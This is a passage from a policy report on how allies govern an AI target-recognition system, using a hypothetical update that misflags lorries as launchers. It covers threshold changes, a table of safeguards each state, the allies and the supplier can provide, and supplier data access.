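The committee replays the images and finds that the old version gives the lorry a score of only 0.61. It then runs both versions on stored footage of 300 lorries with long loads. The old version wrongly flags three and the new one 36. The register contains two reports from C, whose officers had rejected similar nominations on Tuesday and Wednesday. Two reports in two days should have prompted a warning, but the register's staff read new entries only once a week.

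With a threshold of 0.90, the new version flags only three of the lorries, but it finds 82% of real launchers instead of 90%. The allies decide to use 0.90 for strike lists and keep 0.80 for sending a drone for a closer look. They retest the new version before returning it to service. B also changes its second approval so that the approver sees raw footage first, and C has the register's staff check new entries every day.

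A, B and C confirm the new setting within a day. D confirms it for its headquarters but not for a ship that was out of contact and is running the new version with the threshold still at 0.80. The staff notice this because the register lists every installation, not only every country. They reach the ship by radio, and its crew change the threshold by hand.

### What one state can do alone

A state could introduce many of these safeguards without waiting for its allies, but some need agreement between governments or terms in a supplier's contract.

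| Safeguard | One state alone | Allies must agree on | Supplier must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared thresholds | Declare its own rules; opt out of strikes | A common format; when the strictest rule applies | Software that can apply the declarations |
| Labels | Require them before its own forces strike | The items and their meaning | Version numbers and notice of every change |
| Second approval and legal questions | Introduce both | How long partners will wait | Access to the original footage |
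| Halt | Stop its own systems | Who may order and lift a halt | A stop that works without the supplier |
| Logs | Record its own decisions | Format and access | Records that others can read |
| Investigation | Review its own strikes | Membership and confidentiality | Frozen copies and engineers' help |
| Register and withdrawal | Keep a national register | An owner and a duty to report | The right to return to an older version |

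Suppliers will want access to data in return. Tom Barton, an analyst at Janes, told AFP that companies ideally need some access to confidential data to deliver a networked battlefield, according to The Times of Israel's *Integrating AI into defense, states seek delicate balance between armies and industry*. A contract could give a company's engineers supervised access to the data from a failed case. The engineers should advise the investigators but not join them, which is how the US Air Force treats contractors on its safety boards.

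In the same report, Major General Rainer Beeck, a senior NATO cyberspace commander, warned that large powers could get the data they need once a war started, but that it would then be too late to organise it. Incident logs also need to be organised before a war. A small state may not be able to win such terms from a supplier on its own, but it can refuse to strike on a nomination that arrives without a label. If the coalition needs the small state's aircraft, the partner has a reason to supply the label.
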